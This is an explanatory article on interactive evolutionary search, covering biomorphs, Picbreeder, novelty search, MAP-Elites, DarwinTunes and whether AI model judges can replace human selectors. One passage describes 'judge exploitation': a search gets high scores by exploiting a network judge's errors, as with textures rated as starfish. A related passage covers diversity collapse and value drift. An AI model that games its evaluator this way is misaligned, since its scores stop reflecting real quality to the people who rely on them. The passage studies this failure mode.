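# AI Judges in Place of Human Selectors in Open-Ended Search

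## How selection steers an evolutionary search

Interactive evolution is a search method in which a program produces variants of a picture, a sound or a design, a person chooses which of them breed, and the program makes new variants from those. The method goes back to 1986, when the biologist Richard Dawkins published *The Blind Watchmaker* and a program of the same name that bred line drawings called biomorphs. In recent years, researchers have often let AI models do the choosing.

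### Biomorphs and the evolutionary loop

In Dawkins's program, as Bullock (2006) describes it in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, the screen showed a set of symmetrical stick figures, the user picked one, and the program replaced the set with random variants of the chosen figure. By repeating this cycle, Dawkins bred shapes that looked like insects and flowers. Accounts differ on the size of the set. Bullock counts nine drawings, while Dawkins, in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, remembers a parent in the middle with eight offspring around it, which a note in the text corrects to fourteen.

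Each drawing is generated from nine whole numbers, its genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) sets out the drawing rule. Eight genes together determine the lengths and directions of eight arrows, and the ninth determines the number of rounds of branching. The program draws a line along one arrow, then two more lines from its tip along the neighbouring arrows in the list, and so on until the rounds run out. A mutation raises or lowers a single gene by one. Offspring inherit the numbers, and the program draws each new shape from them.

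Every evolutionary search has variation (mutations), inheritance (copied genes) and selection. The selector is whoever or whatever chooses which candidates survive and reproduce. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the usual vocabulary for the rest. A candidate's genome is its stored description, its fitness is its quality, and the fitness function is the equation or simulation that returns that quality as a number. A walking robot's fitness might be its speed. Selection pressure is how strongly selection favours some candidates over others. It is high if only the best candidate breeds and low if nearly all do.

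Biomorphs have no inherent fitness. Every genome produces a well-formed drawing, and every drawing is viable until someone outside the system judges its shape, as *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) notes in comparing several models of artificial life. A second person with different tastes would steer the same stock of mutations toward different drawings.

But the selector can only choose among the variants a search produces. Martin and colleagues examined all 46,118,408 genomes within a fixed range and redrew each figure on a coarse grid, so that figures that looked alike counted as one shape. Some shapes were many orders of magnitude more common than others, and the common ones tended to be simple. In simulated populations with two possible improvements, the more frequent shape often took over first even though the rarer one was fitter. Dull results may therefore be partly due to the program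 that makes the variants rather than to the judge.

Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers in the line of work that began with biomorphs, on subjects from computer graphics to the fitting of hearing aids. Takagi defines interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) narrowly, as evolutionary search in which a person's judgement replaces the computed fitness function. A broader definition includes any evolutionary system with an interactive interface. Users either rate each candidate on a scale or mark the ones to keep. Takagi describes them as having a target in mind, perhaps a vague one, and judging each candidate by how far it seems to be from that target. Since people cannot tell very similar outputs apart, the best result is a region of similar outputs rather than a single point.

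Takagi contrasts IEC with the more conventional approach of modelling how people evaluate things and building that model into the optimiser. Personal preferences are hard to model well, so IEC puts the person into the loop and treats them as a black box. Using a model judge (an AI model that acts as the selector or supplies the scores for selection) is a return to the approach that IEC set aside. Models are far more capable now, but whether they are good enough to stand in for people is an empirical question.

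### Drawing with a small network

Nine genes can produce only a limited range of shapes. Dawkins later raised the number to sixteen, adding genes for segmented bodies and further kinds of symmetry, which greatly widened the range of biomorphs. But a programmer had to write each new gene by hand. Picbreeder, an online service where users breed images and can continue from images that others have published, uses a genome that can grow without a programmer adding genes.

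Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, explain how Picbreeder draws. Each image comes from a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network whose nodes are simple mathematical functions. For each pixel, the program feeds the network the horizontal position x, the vertical position y and the distance d from the centre, and the network returns a brightness. In the colour version, shown in Stanley's slides in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the network returns hue, saturation and brightness.

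A network consisting of a single bell curve applied to x draws a bright vertical band with matching halves, because the curve peaks at x = 0 and falls off equally on both sides. A sine of x gives regular stripes, and a bell curve of d gives a soft disc. If the bell curve of x feeds into a second function that has no other input, the picture still has matching halves, because the second function receives the same number at x and at −x. Simple networks can therefore produce symmetry and repetition. Because the genome is a formula, not a set of pixels, the program can draw the picture at any size.

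The networks evolve through an algorithm called NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT). It starts from very small networks, which in Picbreeder have five connections and one hidden node (a node between the inputs and the output). Over the generations, mutations add nodes and connections, which allow detail that the smaller networks could not express. This process does not favour good pictures. Stanley calls the space of possible images "desolate" because nearly all networks with random structure and weights produce images that look much the same. Images worth looking at have to come from many rounds of selection.

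### Searching without a target

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that steering an evolutionary search by rewarding progress towards a goal can fail for a reason that no cleverer algorithm removes. They give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart seems the obvious way to escape, but it tightens the weave. Pushing them together works, though it looks like a step backwards. A fitness function that rewards apparent progress discards this useful step, and Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive. The discarded step is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that leads to a later one but need not resemble it.

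They propose novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program keeps an archive, a stored collection of earlier results, and measures how sparsely populated the neighbourhood of each new candidate is. *NOVELEAT*, which builds on the method, gives the measure as the average distance to the k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

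Here x is the new candidate, the μ's are its neighbours, and the experimenter sets k by trial. In a deceptive maze, robots bred for novelty reached the exit in significantly fewer trials than robots bred to get closer to it, and in a second task two-legged walkers got further. Lehman and Stanley say the method is no panacea, and Mouret and Clune add that it works poorly in very large spaces of behaviour. It also still requires judgement, because someone has to decide what "distance" means, and a robot that is new by one measure may be a repeat by another.

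Quality-diversity search reintroduces selection for quality by keeping the best candidate found in each of many niches. The standard algorithm is Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites (multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites).

1. The user picks a measure of performance (a robot's speed, say) and a few features of interest (its height and weight), and divides the range of the features into cells.
2. The program generates some random genomes, measures each one, and puts it in the cell that matches its features. Where several land in one cell, only the best stays.
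3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the occupant, sometimes mixing in genes from another.
4. It measures the copy's performance and features.
5. If the matching cell is empty, or its occupant performs worse, the copy moves in. Otherwise the program discards it. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

The copy can land in a different cell from its parent, so a slow, heavy robot can become the ancestor of the fastest light one. The search produces a map of good solutions rather than a single winner, and these solutions are varied by design, but only in the features that the user chose. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, expects the occupants of different cells to share much of their genetic makeup, since high performers tend to have a lot in common. In this loop, a model judge can supply the performance score or decide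 which cell a candidate belongs to.

### Open-endedness depends on an observer

Novelty search is an early example of open-ended search, which has no fixed target and is meant to keep producing new and meaningful things. This working definition depends largely on what counts as "meaningful". In artificial life, open-endedness usually means the ongoing production of novel, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity, but *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no full consensus on a definition.

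Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build the judge into the definition. An observer watches a system turn out a sequence of artifacts, such as pictures or scientific papers, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, however far one looks ahead, something harder to predict is still to come. For every t and every later T there is a T′ beyond T with

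E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E stands for the average over chance. The system is learnable if a longer history always helps, so that for t < t′ < T

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps surprising them and what they have already seen helps them predict what comes next. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and has nothing new left to learn. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels is not open-ended either, because although it keeps surprising the observer, the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

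Hughes and colleagues call the choice of observer "a free parameter of great importance". They give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could never learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject would understand them without surprise, so the system is open-ended only for the student. The observer also determines what is interesting by choosing which prediction errors count. For example, someone reading a lab's papers tries to anticipate the methods and ignores the font.

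If this is right, replacing a person with a model makes judging cheaper but can also change whether the search counts as open-ended. A stream of images could stay novel and learnable to a model long after people had begun to find them all alike, and it would then be open-ended for the model but not for people. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. They treat people as the most important observers, and use the term "proxy observer" for a judge inside the system that steers it towards what the outside observer would find new and learnable. They are hopeful that models trained on vast amounts of human data can play this part.

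*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) warns against assuming that current language models have anything like a universal notion of what is interesting. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), when exploring agents take their sense of interest from a model, it is not compared with what people actually select. The lack of a comparison does not show that the models are wrong.

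In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object to the definition itself, because a system can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. Their alternative applies to problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. They measure the minimum an agent must know about its environment to earn a given average reward, and they call the environment open-ended if some agent can keep that minimum growing in proportion to time. This definition needs no observer, but it does need a reward. In a search for pictures or research ideas, the selector supplies that reward, so the definition still depends on a judge.

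### Models as judges

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images and text as input. Some VLMs answer in text, so one can ask which of two pictures is more interesting. Others return only a score for how similar an image and a caption are. They compute it by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that represent images or texts so that similar items lie close together. Novelty search can also use the distance between embeddings to measure how different two pictures are, although a person may see little difference between pictures whose embeddings are far apart.

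A search tests an AI judge in a way that a single question does not. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) lists generating images that fool neural networks among the uses of MAP-Elites. If a picture's fitness is a network's confidence that it shows a starfish, the search keeps any pattern that raises that confidence. It may end with a texture that scores very high but that no person would take for a starfish. This is judge exploitation, which means scoring high through the judge's errors rather than through real quality.

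A judge can also harm a search without misjudging any single candidate. Suppose it scores faces slightly above landscapes, so that faces leave one and a half times as many offspring, and offspring are always the same kind as their parents. A population that starts with equal numbers of each will have about 58 faces for every landscape after ten generations. This narrowing of a search to variations on a few forms is called diversity collapse. The problem predates model judges. Mouret and Clune note that search algorithms tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even with techniques meant to prevent it.

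Value drift is a slower process, in which a gap grows between the standard used to select candidates and what the people concerned value. For example, a wallpaper company might train a judge on its customers' choices and leave it running for years. The judge may match the customers well at first, but its standard stays fixed while their taste changes. People's preferences also fluctuate from day to day, but Takagi cites simulations in which such noise did little harm to an evolutionary search. Daily fluctuations tend to cancel out, whereas the error from drift keeps the same direction as each generation of patterns builds on the last.

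## Human selectors: fatigue, inconsistency and voting

People judge slowly and get tired, while a computer can keep producing variants indefinitely. Takagi called fatigue the biggest remaining problem in interactive evolutionary computation in 2001 and, in *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2018), still counted reducing it among the field's three main lines of research. People also rate the same thing differently at different times, and they disagree with each other. How much a tireless and consistent model judge would help depends on how much harm each of these weaknesses does.

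### Measuring a distance in the mind

Takagi's users judge the distance between an output and the target in their minds. This distance is in a psychological space whose dimensions are impressions such as "cheerful" or "gloomy". The program searches for parameters that make the distance small, but it searches a different space, which has one dimension for each number it can vary. The search never determines where the target is or what the psychological dimensions are.

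In *User Interface of an Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Speech Processing* (Todoroki and Takagi, 2000), volunteers listened to distorted speech and bred filters to make it clearer. Each filter had six genes, one per frequency band, which set the band's amplification between −32 and +32 decibels. With eight bits per gene, there were 2⁴⁸ possible filters, or about 281 trillion. Each volunteer rated 20 filters per generation for five generations, making 100 judgements in total.

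Finding a good filter in a hundred judgements is plausible because the optimum is a region of filters that sound alike, not a single filter. Suppose a listener notices no difference between settings within a span of 16 decibels, a quarter of the range, on each of the six bands. The region then fills (1/4)⁶, or one part in 4,096, of the space. A hundred filters picked at random would still all miss it about 98% of the time, so the listener's selections must guide the search towards it.

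Takagi describes a project in which three professional tasters evolved blends of five kinds of coffee bean until they could not distinguish the final blend from a target coffee. The police also have a single target when they search for a particular face. In other tasks, the user wants a wide region of the search space. A car company planning the successor to a popular model, for example, would like several designs that share a family resemblance.

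### How much one person can judge

Screen space limits how many pictures a generation can contain. Sounds and films have to be played one after another, so their number is limited by how many the user can remember. Fatigue limits the number of generations, and Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20. Someone who looks at 15 images in each of 20 generations makes 300 judgements.

Evolutionary searches usually improve fastest at the start, which suits the limits of human selectors. In one study that Takagi surveys, children selected among nine moving Lego robots and got interesting behaviour after five to seven generations. When people evolved the lighting for a computer-generated scene, the method significantly helped those with little or no design experience, but not experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights by hand.

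Rating every candidate gives the search more information than only marking the ones to keep, but it is also more tiring, partly because users must make distinctions they can't make reliably, such as whether a picture deserves 62 or 63 points out of 100. Takagi and colleagues therefore tried scales with five or seven levels, and users reported significantly less fatigue. Coarser scales introduce rounding error, which makes the search converge more slowly, but in simulation the slowdown became significant only after several tens or hundreds of generations, so a user who stops at 20 would hardly notice it.

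Todoroki and Takagi tested three changes to the display on their speech filters.

- Eighteen people compared different ways of choosing the sentence they heard. Using a new sentence for each generation was easier and less tiring than using one sentence throughout. Giving every filter its own sentence produced worse final results than using a single one, presumably because listeners could no longer compare the filters directly.
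- Fifteen people tried a version that let them replay the best filter from the previous generation as a reference. Of the twelve with a preference, eleven found this version easier and less tiring. Nine of eleven also thought that the search converged faster, which falls just short of statistical significance.
- Another version played one filter at a time and moved on as soon as the user gave a rating. Nine of ten people found it easier, and they finished significantly sooner. But the experimenters asked only about ease and tiredness, so the faster judgements may have produced worse filters.

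Other ideas worked less well. Displaying candidates in order of their predicted ratings did not significantly reduce fatigue, although the predictions were good. A method that sped up the early generations on mathematical test problems also did not significantly reduce fatigue when people used it to draw faces.

Users can also save effort by controlling the variation themselves. In a system for reconstructing a face from memory, users could freeze a feature that already looked right to protect it from mutation. Each step took 30% longer, but the search took less time overall and the faces came significantly closer to the target. Another method shows the population on a two-dimensional map, and the user points to a promising spot. On test functions, a search using this map with 20 candidates converged like an ordinary search with 100 to 1,000 candidates. Those functions have computable answers,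 so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

In *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011) tried to give users candidates more worth looking at. Their program takes ten offspring of an image and counts how many have colour and brightness measurements in a region where none of 1,200 reference images fall. It favours images with high counts, but the user still chooses by eye. Users consistently rated this version as more creative and novel than versions that used random search or a simple measure of distance. Kowaliw and colleagues also reviewed attempts to replace the user with a formula or a trained network. They thought these had achieved some success, but that a person was still needed with the technology of 2011.

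### Random error and changes of mind

Takagi gives two reasons why someone might rate the same sound differently the second time. They may judge its distance from the target differently even though the target has not changed, which is random error. Or the target itself may have changed because they now want something else.

Random error slows progress but does not stop it, because selection only needs to favor the better candidate more often than not. Suppose one sound deserves a 4 and another a 3, and each rating carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The listener will still rate the better sound higher about 76% of the time. Such noise also did little harm in the simulations that Takagi cites, which are more realistic than this example because the researchers used fluctuations they had measured in people's ratings.

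A change of mind, by contrast, can mean that much of the earlier selection was in the wrong direction. If a user breeds cheerful faces for ten generations and then decides on a sinister one, the population is full of cheerful faces. Ratings alone do not show which of the two has happened, because they change in both cases.

Ratings can also change when neither the user's accuracy nor the target has changed. Takagi points out that people rate candidates relative to the rest of the generation. Most of Todoroki and Takagi's tests required this, since users had to give the best filter in each generation the top mark and the worst the bottom mark. A mediocre filter could thus score five in the first generation and one in the last. According to Todoroki and Takagi, tired users also lose their basis for judging after many generations and start to use an imprecise scale, so random error probably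 grows during a session.

An experiment could separate these causes by showing some early candidates twice more near the end of a session, unlabelled and among the same neighbours as before. If the two late ratings agree but differ from the early one, the user has probably changed their mind. If all three differ, the user is inconsistent. No published study of interactive evolution seems to have done this. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the search tolerates noisy ratings, but weak evidence that it tolerates users who change their minds.

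Changes of mind are also not obviously a fault. Takagi describes a system that helped children write stories. It showed them sequences of four pictures, they chose the two they liked best, and it bred new sequences from those. Takagi thought the ideas children had along the way were more valuable than the final sequence. A program that learned to predict a child's choices from earlier ones would treat such a new idea as an error.

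### Pooling votes

If one person can make only a few hundred judgements, more people can share the work. Picbreeder does this by letting users continue from each other's images, which is called branching. Other projects have kept a single population and merged everyone's votes into one fitness score.

Electric Sheep, a screen-saver begun in 1999, uses idle computers to draw animated fractals called sheep. In *The Interpretation of Dreams*, Draves explains that each sheep grows from a string of 120 numbers. Users press the up arrow if they like the sheep on their screen and the down arrow if they dislike it. Popular sheep live longer and are more likely to breed, and the server also makes some new sheep at random. A sheep was born about every five minutes and the server had room for around thirty, so the average sheep lasted roughly two and a half hours.

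In Electric Sheep, nobody has to work through a screenful of candidates, which largely removes fatigue. But the votes come only from people who happen to be watching and care enough to press a key. Users could also design animations by hand. Draves (2005) studied 11 weeks of data and concluded in *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver* that the system amplified the creativity of its human designers more than it optimised a fitness function. So the quality of the animations is poor evidence for what voting alone can do.

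The Living Image Project was a website where a single developer posted 100 images per generation and visitors voted, more than once if they wished, by clicking on the ones they liked. Small networks drew the images, much as in Picbreeder, and the votes served directly as fitness. The developer reported in *Update on Living Image project* (2006) that collecting the roughly 300 votes needed for a generation took two to four weeks. The images had grown more complex for a couple of generations and then seemed to level off. By generation 24, the developer wrote in *Living Image* (2007), a generation needed about a thousand votes, and it was still unclear whether the images were permanently stuck. The project ended after reaching generation 25, barely more generations than one person can manage alone.

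Three hundred votes also provide little information for selection. They average three per image, and if visitors had clicked at random, the most-clicked of the 100 images would still have received about eight. With a thousand votes, the average is ten and the most-clicked image would get about 18 by chance, so vote counts are a more reliable sign of preference, but collecting them takes longer. The plateau could have come from noisy votes, from how the networks drew and mutated, or from visitors preferring different things. Without a comparison population, the developer could not tell which.

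### Merging designs rather than ratings

Szumlanski, Wu and Hughes (2006) studied conflict between users directly in *Conflict Resolution and a Framework for Collaborative Interactive Evolution*. To spare people from judging every generation, they asked for input only once a day. Ten users each designed a fictional character by choosing one of eight options for each of twelve traits, such as hair style, hat and curiosity. An evolutionary search then ran for 100 generations to combine the ten designs. A second group of ten repeated the exercise.

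They tried two fitness functions. One gave a character a point for every user who had asked for each of its traits. The character with the highest possible score is simply the one with the most popular option for every trait, so this function is close to a majority vote. The other looked at how many traits a character shared with each user's design and rewarded both extremes:

| Traits matched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
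|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Szumlanski and colleagues wanted to satisfy many users well without completely ignoring anyone, but in practice the function discourages compromise. If two users' designs share one trait, a copy of the first user's character earns 12 points for that user and 9 for the other, 21 in total. A character that splits the remaining traits as evenly as possible matches seven of one user's traits and six of the other's, and earns only 13 points in total.

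Each day the users voted on six characters. Four were evolved, two with each fitness function. Of the other two, one had the most frequently requested option for every trait, and the other was an average of the users' choices. The evolved characters won 70% of the votes in the first group and 67% in the second, which Szumlanski and colleagues took as a success for evolution. But random voting would also have given four of the six characters 67% of the votes. In the second group, the function that rewards extremes got 21 of 51 votes, the best single result, but this is also within the range of chance. Users in that group spent much longer looking at evolved characters, though the position of the characters on the page may partly explain this.

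Averaging tends to give "middle-of-the-road values", as Szumlanski and colleagues say, but for some traits the middle value means nothing. If half the users ask for hat 1 and half for hat 7, the average is hat 4, which nobody asked for and which need not be a compromise between the two. Averaging people's ratings of finished characters would avoid this problem.

### DarwinTunes

The largest of these experiments concerned music. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, evolved short audio loops for 2,513 generations under the ratings of 6,931 listeners. The project was called DarwinTunes, and New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* describes the procedure:

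1. The researchers mated two random loops and let their descendants breed for 100 generations without selection, to get a varied population of 100.
2. Visitors to a website heard eight-second loops in random order and rated them from one to five, without seeing other people's ratings.
3. Once 20 loops had ratings, the ten best formed pairs, and each pair had four offspring. The ten worst were removed.
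4. The offspring replaced their parents, and the cycle began again.

The listeners gave 85,533 ratings, but only about twelve each on average, so fatigue can hardly have mattered. According to OpenEvo's *Darwin Tunes*, the program averaged each loop's score over multiple visitors. But the 50,480 loops received only about 1.7 ratings each on average, so survival often depended on the opinion of one or two people. Opinions were pooled mostly over time, as different listeners rated successive generations of a loop's descendants.

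To find out whether the music had improved, the researchers drew 2,000 loops from the whole history and asked listeners to rate them afresh. This put early and late loops on a common scale, unlike the ordinary ratings, which were made within a single generation. The new ratings pool different people, so they cannot be used to tell whether any individual listener's taste changed. Average appeal rose quickly for 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. The clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythms, which were also measured, followed a similar pattern. Both were much higher than in control populations that had evolved without selection, so the listeners' choices affected the music even at 1.7 ratings per loop.

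MacCallum and colleagues looked for the cause of the plateau with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)] / w̄

Here z is a loop's appeal, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is its offspring's average appeal minus its own. A bar marks an average over the population. The first term measures selection and is positive if more appealing loops have more offspring. The second measures transmission and is negative if offspring tend to be worse than their parents. Suppose 20 loops average 3.0 points and the ten that breed average 3.4. Selection then contributes +0.4. If the offspring average 0.4 less than their parents, average appeal stays at 3.0, even though the listeners are choosing as well as before.

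MacCallum and colleagues found that this second term was mostly responsible, because loops passed on their qualities less faithfully as evolution went on. MacCallum told New Atlas that random mixing broke up good combinations as the loops became more complex, so that a child might inherit two basslines and no tune. The BEACON Center, summarising a commentary by Chris Adami, gives a similar explanation. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, appeal levelled off below the estimated peak, so there was still better music for listeners to prefer. Discarding every parent after one round of breeding probably made the problem worse, since a good loop was lost even if none of its offspring was as good. The project later changed its method to mix like with like.

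Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of Psychological Bias Separates Cultural from Biological Evolution*, object that DarwinTunes exaggerates the role of selection in culture. Its mutations are random, whereas people who pass on a song or a story change it in ways that suit their own minds. They cite experiments in which artificial languages acquired basic properties of real ones without selection, because each learner reshaped them a little. They question how far the DarwinTunes result applies to real music, but not the result itself. Their objection also suggests that people could contribute more to an evolutionary search if they could edit as well as choose, which fits the success of letting users freeze parts of a face.

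### Do conflicting votes give mediocre results?

People usually worry that merged voting will make the search settle on things that nobody dislikes and nobody loves, but that risk depends on how the votes are merged. Suppose half the voters rate a divisive picture 5 and the other half rate it 1, while everyone rates a safe picture 3 or 4, for an average of 3.2. Averaging all the votes favours the safe picture, by 3.2 to 3.0. If each voter instead clicks on a favourite, as on the Living Image site, the two pictures get half the votes each. If each picture gets only one rating, which is close to what happened in DarwinTunes, then half the time the divisive picture gets a 5 and beats the safe one.

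Averaging many ratings favours safe candidates, but these projects give little evidence that merged voting produces mediocre results in general. In DarwinTunes, thousands of listeners with presumably different tastes made the loops much more appealing, and the plateau came mainly from the breeding. The results of Szumlanski and colleagues are too close to chance to show that averaging is worse than the alternatives. Electric Sheep and the Living Image Project had no suitable comparison.

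A direct test would give a crowd and several individuals the same starting population and the same number of judgements, then ask other people to rate the results. It would have to record the spread of those ratings as well as the average. DarwinTunes measured success by average appeal, so a loop that half the listeners loved and half hated could score the same as one that everybody found passable.

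## Picbreeder: many people selecting without a shared goal

Each Picbreeder user bred images alone, and the site kept everything they published, so it didn't have to reconcile people's different preferences as projects that merge votes do. The site opened in August 2007, and *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports on its first three years. The site's images later became the test case for the claim that a search with a fixed target cannot find what people find when they have no particular goal.

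### From browsing to publishing

A session usually began in the gallery. The front page showed the highest-rated images, the most frequently branched images, some well-rated recent images and eight images picked at random. When a user chose to branch from an image they liked, the site loaded a copy of its network and displayed 15 variants. The user marked one to 14 of them and pressed a button. The program then mated the marked images (if there were several), mutated the results and displayed 15 new variants.

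Users could also start from scratch with a random set of very simple networks. While breeding images, they could go back a generation, ask for new offspring if none appealed, choose between small and large mutations, or breed shape and colour separately. When satisfied, they picked one image, tagged it and published it. Other people browsing the site saw only this final image.

Branching reduces fatigue because users don't have to repeat the work that went into an image. In one example, breeding a landscape from scratch took 40 generations. Branching from it produced a different landscape in 14, because the shoreline, skyline and general layout were already there. A line of descent could run for hundreds of generations while each person worked through only their own session.

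Branching also makes merging votes unnecessary, because a branch copies its parent and leaves the original in place. One user can turn a face into an owl while another turns it into a mask, and a third can still go back to the face.

### What the users made

By August 2010 the gallery held over 7,500 images, 827 of them bred by Secretan and colleagues. Users had made 88.1% of the images by branching from an existing image. Sessions were about as long as in other interactive evolution, with an average of 20 generations per published image and a median of 11. But the average image had a total of 151 generations, including those inherited from its ancestors, spread over almost ten earlier sessions.

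Those generations would have achieved little without a selector. When Secretan and colleagues evolved networks for similar numbers of generations with a program picking the parents at random, the resulting pictures had some structure but did not look like anything familiar.

The site counted an image as top-rated if it had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Of the 763 top-rated images, only 15 (1.97%) took 20 generations or fewer, the most that Takagi expects of one person. This is good evidence that branching took users further than they would have got alone. The evidence that going further made the images better is much weaker. Top-rated images took 154 generations on average, hardly more than the 151 for all images, and the correlation between rating and number of generations was only 0.088, which means a linear relationship accounts for less than 1% of the variation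 in ratings.

Some of this weakness may come from the data. The average image received only 1.37 ratings, so the scores were noisy. Users also published only what they liked, which kept the worst results of short lineages out of the comparison.

Ten of the roughly 500 registered users published over half of the top-rated images, and one user published more than 2,500 images, about a third of the gallery. The median user had no influence on anyone else through branching. Some of the long lineages may therefore consist largely of one person branching repeatedly from their own images, and the averages do not separate these from lineages built by different people. Lineages of the second kind did exist, though, and Secretan and colleagues show one family tree with contributions from 30 users.

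### Good images from unremarkable parents

Most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents. Secretan and colleagues do not give the exact share, but it can be estimated from their averages. Each top-rated image had 0.37 top-rated children on average, so about 282 of the 763 (37%) had a top-rated parent. The average across the whole gallery was 0.09, so about 675 top-rated images had a parent of any kind. Roughly 390, or half of the top-rated images, therefore came from parents outside the category. The rest started from scratch. If the site had let people breed only from top-rated images, it would have blocked the routes by which users reached about half of them.

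Top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image, but about four times as many users branched from them (1.09 per image, against 0.27), probably in part because the front page displayed them. A branch from a top-rated image may therefore have been no more likely to produce a top-rated child than any other branch, so ratings may not have been a useful guide to where to branch. This comparison is rough, because one user could branch from the same image several times, but it suggests that a model judge could predict people's ratings well and still choose parents poorly.

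### Trying to breed the same images again

Woolley and Stanley tested what happens when Picbreeder's algorithm has a target. They chose six greyscale images from the site. Users had bred five, and the sixth, called Simple, was a random image from the first generation. Woolley and Stanley then ran Picbreeder's software with a formula in place of the user.

The formula compares a candidate with the target feature by feature. The features are the brightness of each pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For a candidate's feature c and the matching target feature t, the difference is

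d(c, t) = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

which is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 as the two move apart. A candidate's fitness is 1 minus the square of its average difference. Woolley and Stanley counted a run as successful if fitness rose above 0.75, having checked by eye that images above this level were reasonable copies.

Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15.

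| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations in successful runs | Original functions / connections | Re-evolved functions / connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 6 / 5 | 19.5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 / 7 | 20.3 / 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 10 / 16 | 18 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 9 / 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 25 / 75 | – |
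| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 23 / 57 | – |

Users reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 images each, or 1,110 images along its line of descent. Each failed run went through 4.5 million candidates.

The formula can guide the search, at least in the easiest case. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for Simple and left only its five connection weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, with a median of 135 generations. The search ran into trouble when it also had to find the structure.

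Even the successful networks had two to five times as many connections as the originals for Crescent and Simple, and one and a half times as many for the Eye. Woolley and Stanley attribute the extra connections to the use of a target image, because the fitness function rewards any small patch that makes the picture more similar to it. The search therefore keeps adding structure patch by patch and misses the simple rule behind the whole picture.

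The failed runs cast some doubt on this explanation. In the runs that Woolley and Stanley display, the best networks had between 12 and 27 functions whatever the target. Those for the skull and the butterfly had at most about half as many connections as the originals. With these settings, the algorithm may just tend towards networks of about 20 functions, which have more functions than a crescent needs but too little structure for a skull.

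### The stepping-stone argument

Woolley and Stanley argue that the failures happened mainly because the steps leading to an image often look nothing like it. The skull's ancestors include shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A single user evolved the eye over 12 generations, and for about the first seven it looked nothing like an eye. People kept these intermediate images because they liked them as they were.

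A formula that measures resemblance to a skull gives the doughnut a low score, so the search discards it and keeps something slightly more skull-like that may never lead to a skull. A better measure doesn't help, because it would give the doughnut a low score even more reliably. In the one run that rediscovered the eye, the intermediate images did resemble the target, and Woolley and Stanley think this is why it took 4,840 generations. They expect the problem to grow with the complexity of the target.

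This is the same kind of deception as in Lehman and Stanley's finger trap, but Picbreeder recorded the actual routes. Picbreeder also shows how a search can keep the right intermediate results without anyone knowing which ones they are. Users with different tastes keep different images, and the gallery stores them all until someone sees a use for one. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) gives the same reason for preserving diversity in automated searches.

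Users' experience on Picbreeder fits the argument. Those who arrived wanting a particular image, such as a butterfly, often found the site frustrating. Beginners with no particular image in mind frequently found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations, often by branching. These are Woolley and Stanley's impressions, and they did not run a controlled comparison.

### How much the failures prove

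Woolley and Stanley chose their target images after Picbreeder's users had found them. Nobody had asked the users for the skull image, and they found it only once. Failing to find it again doesn't show that a search method is poor, because with so many possible images, reaching the same one twice is nearly impossible.

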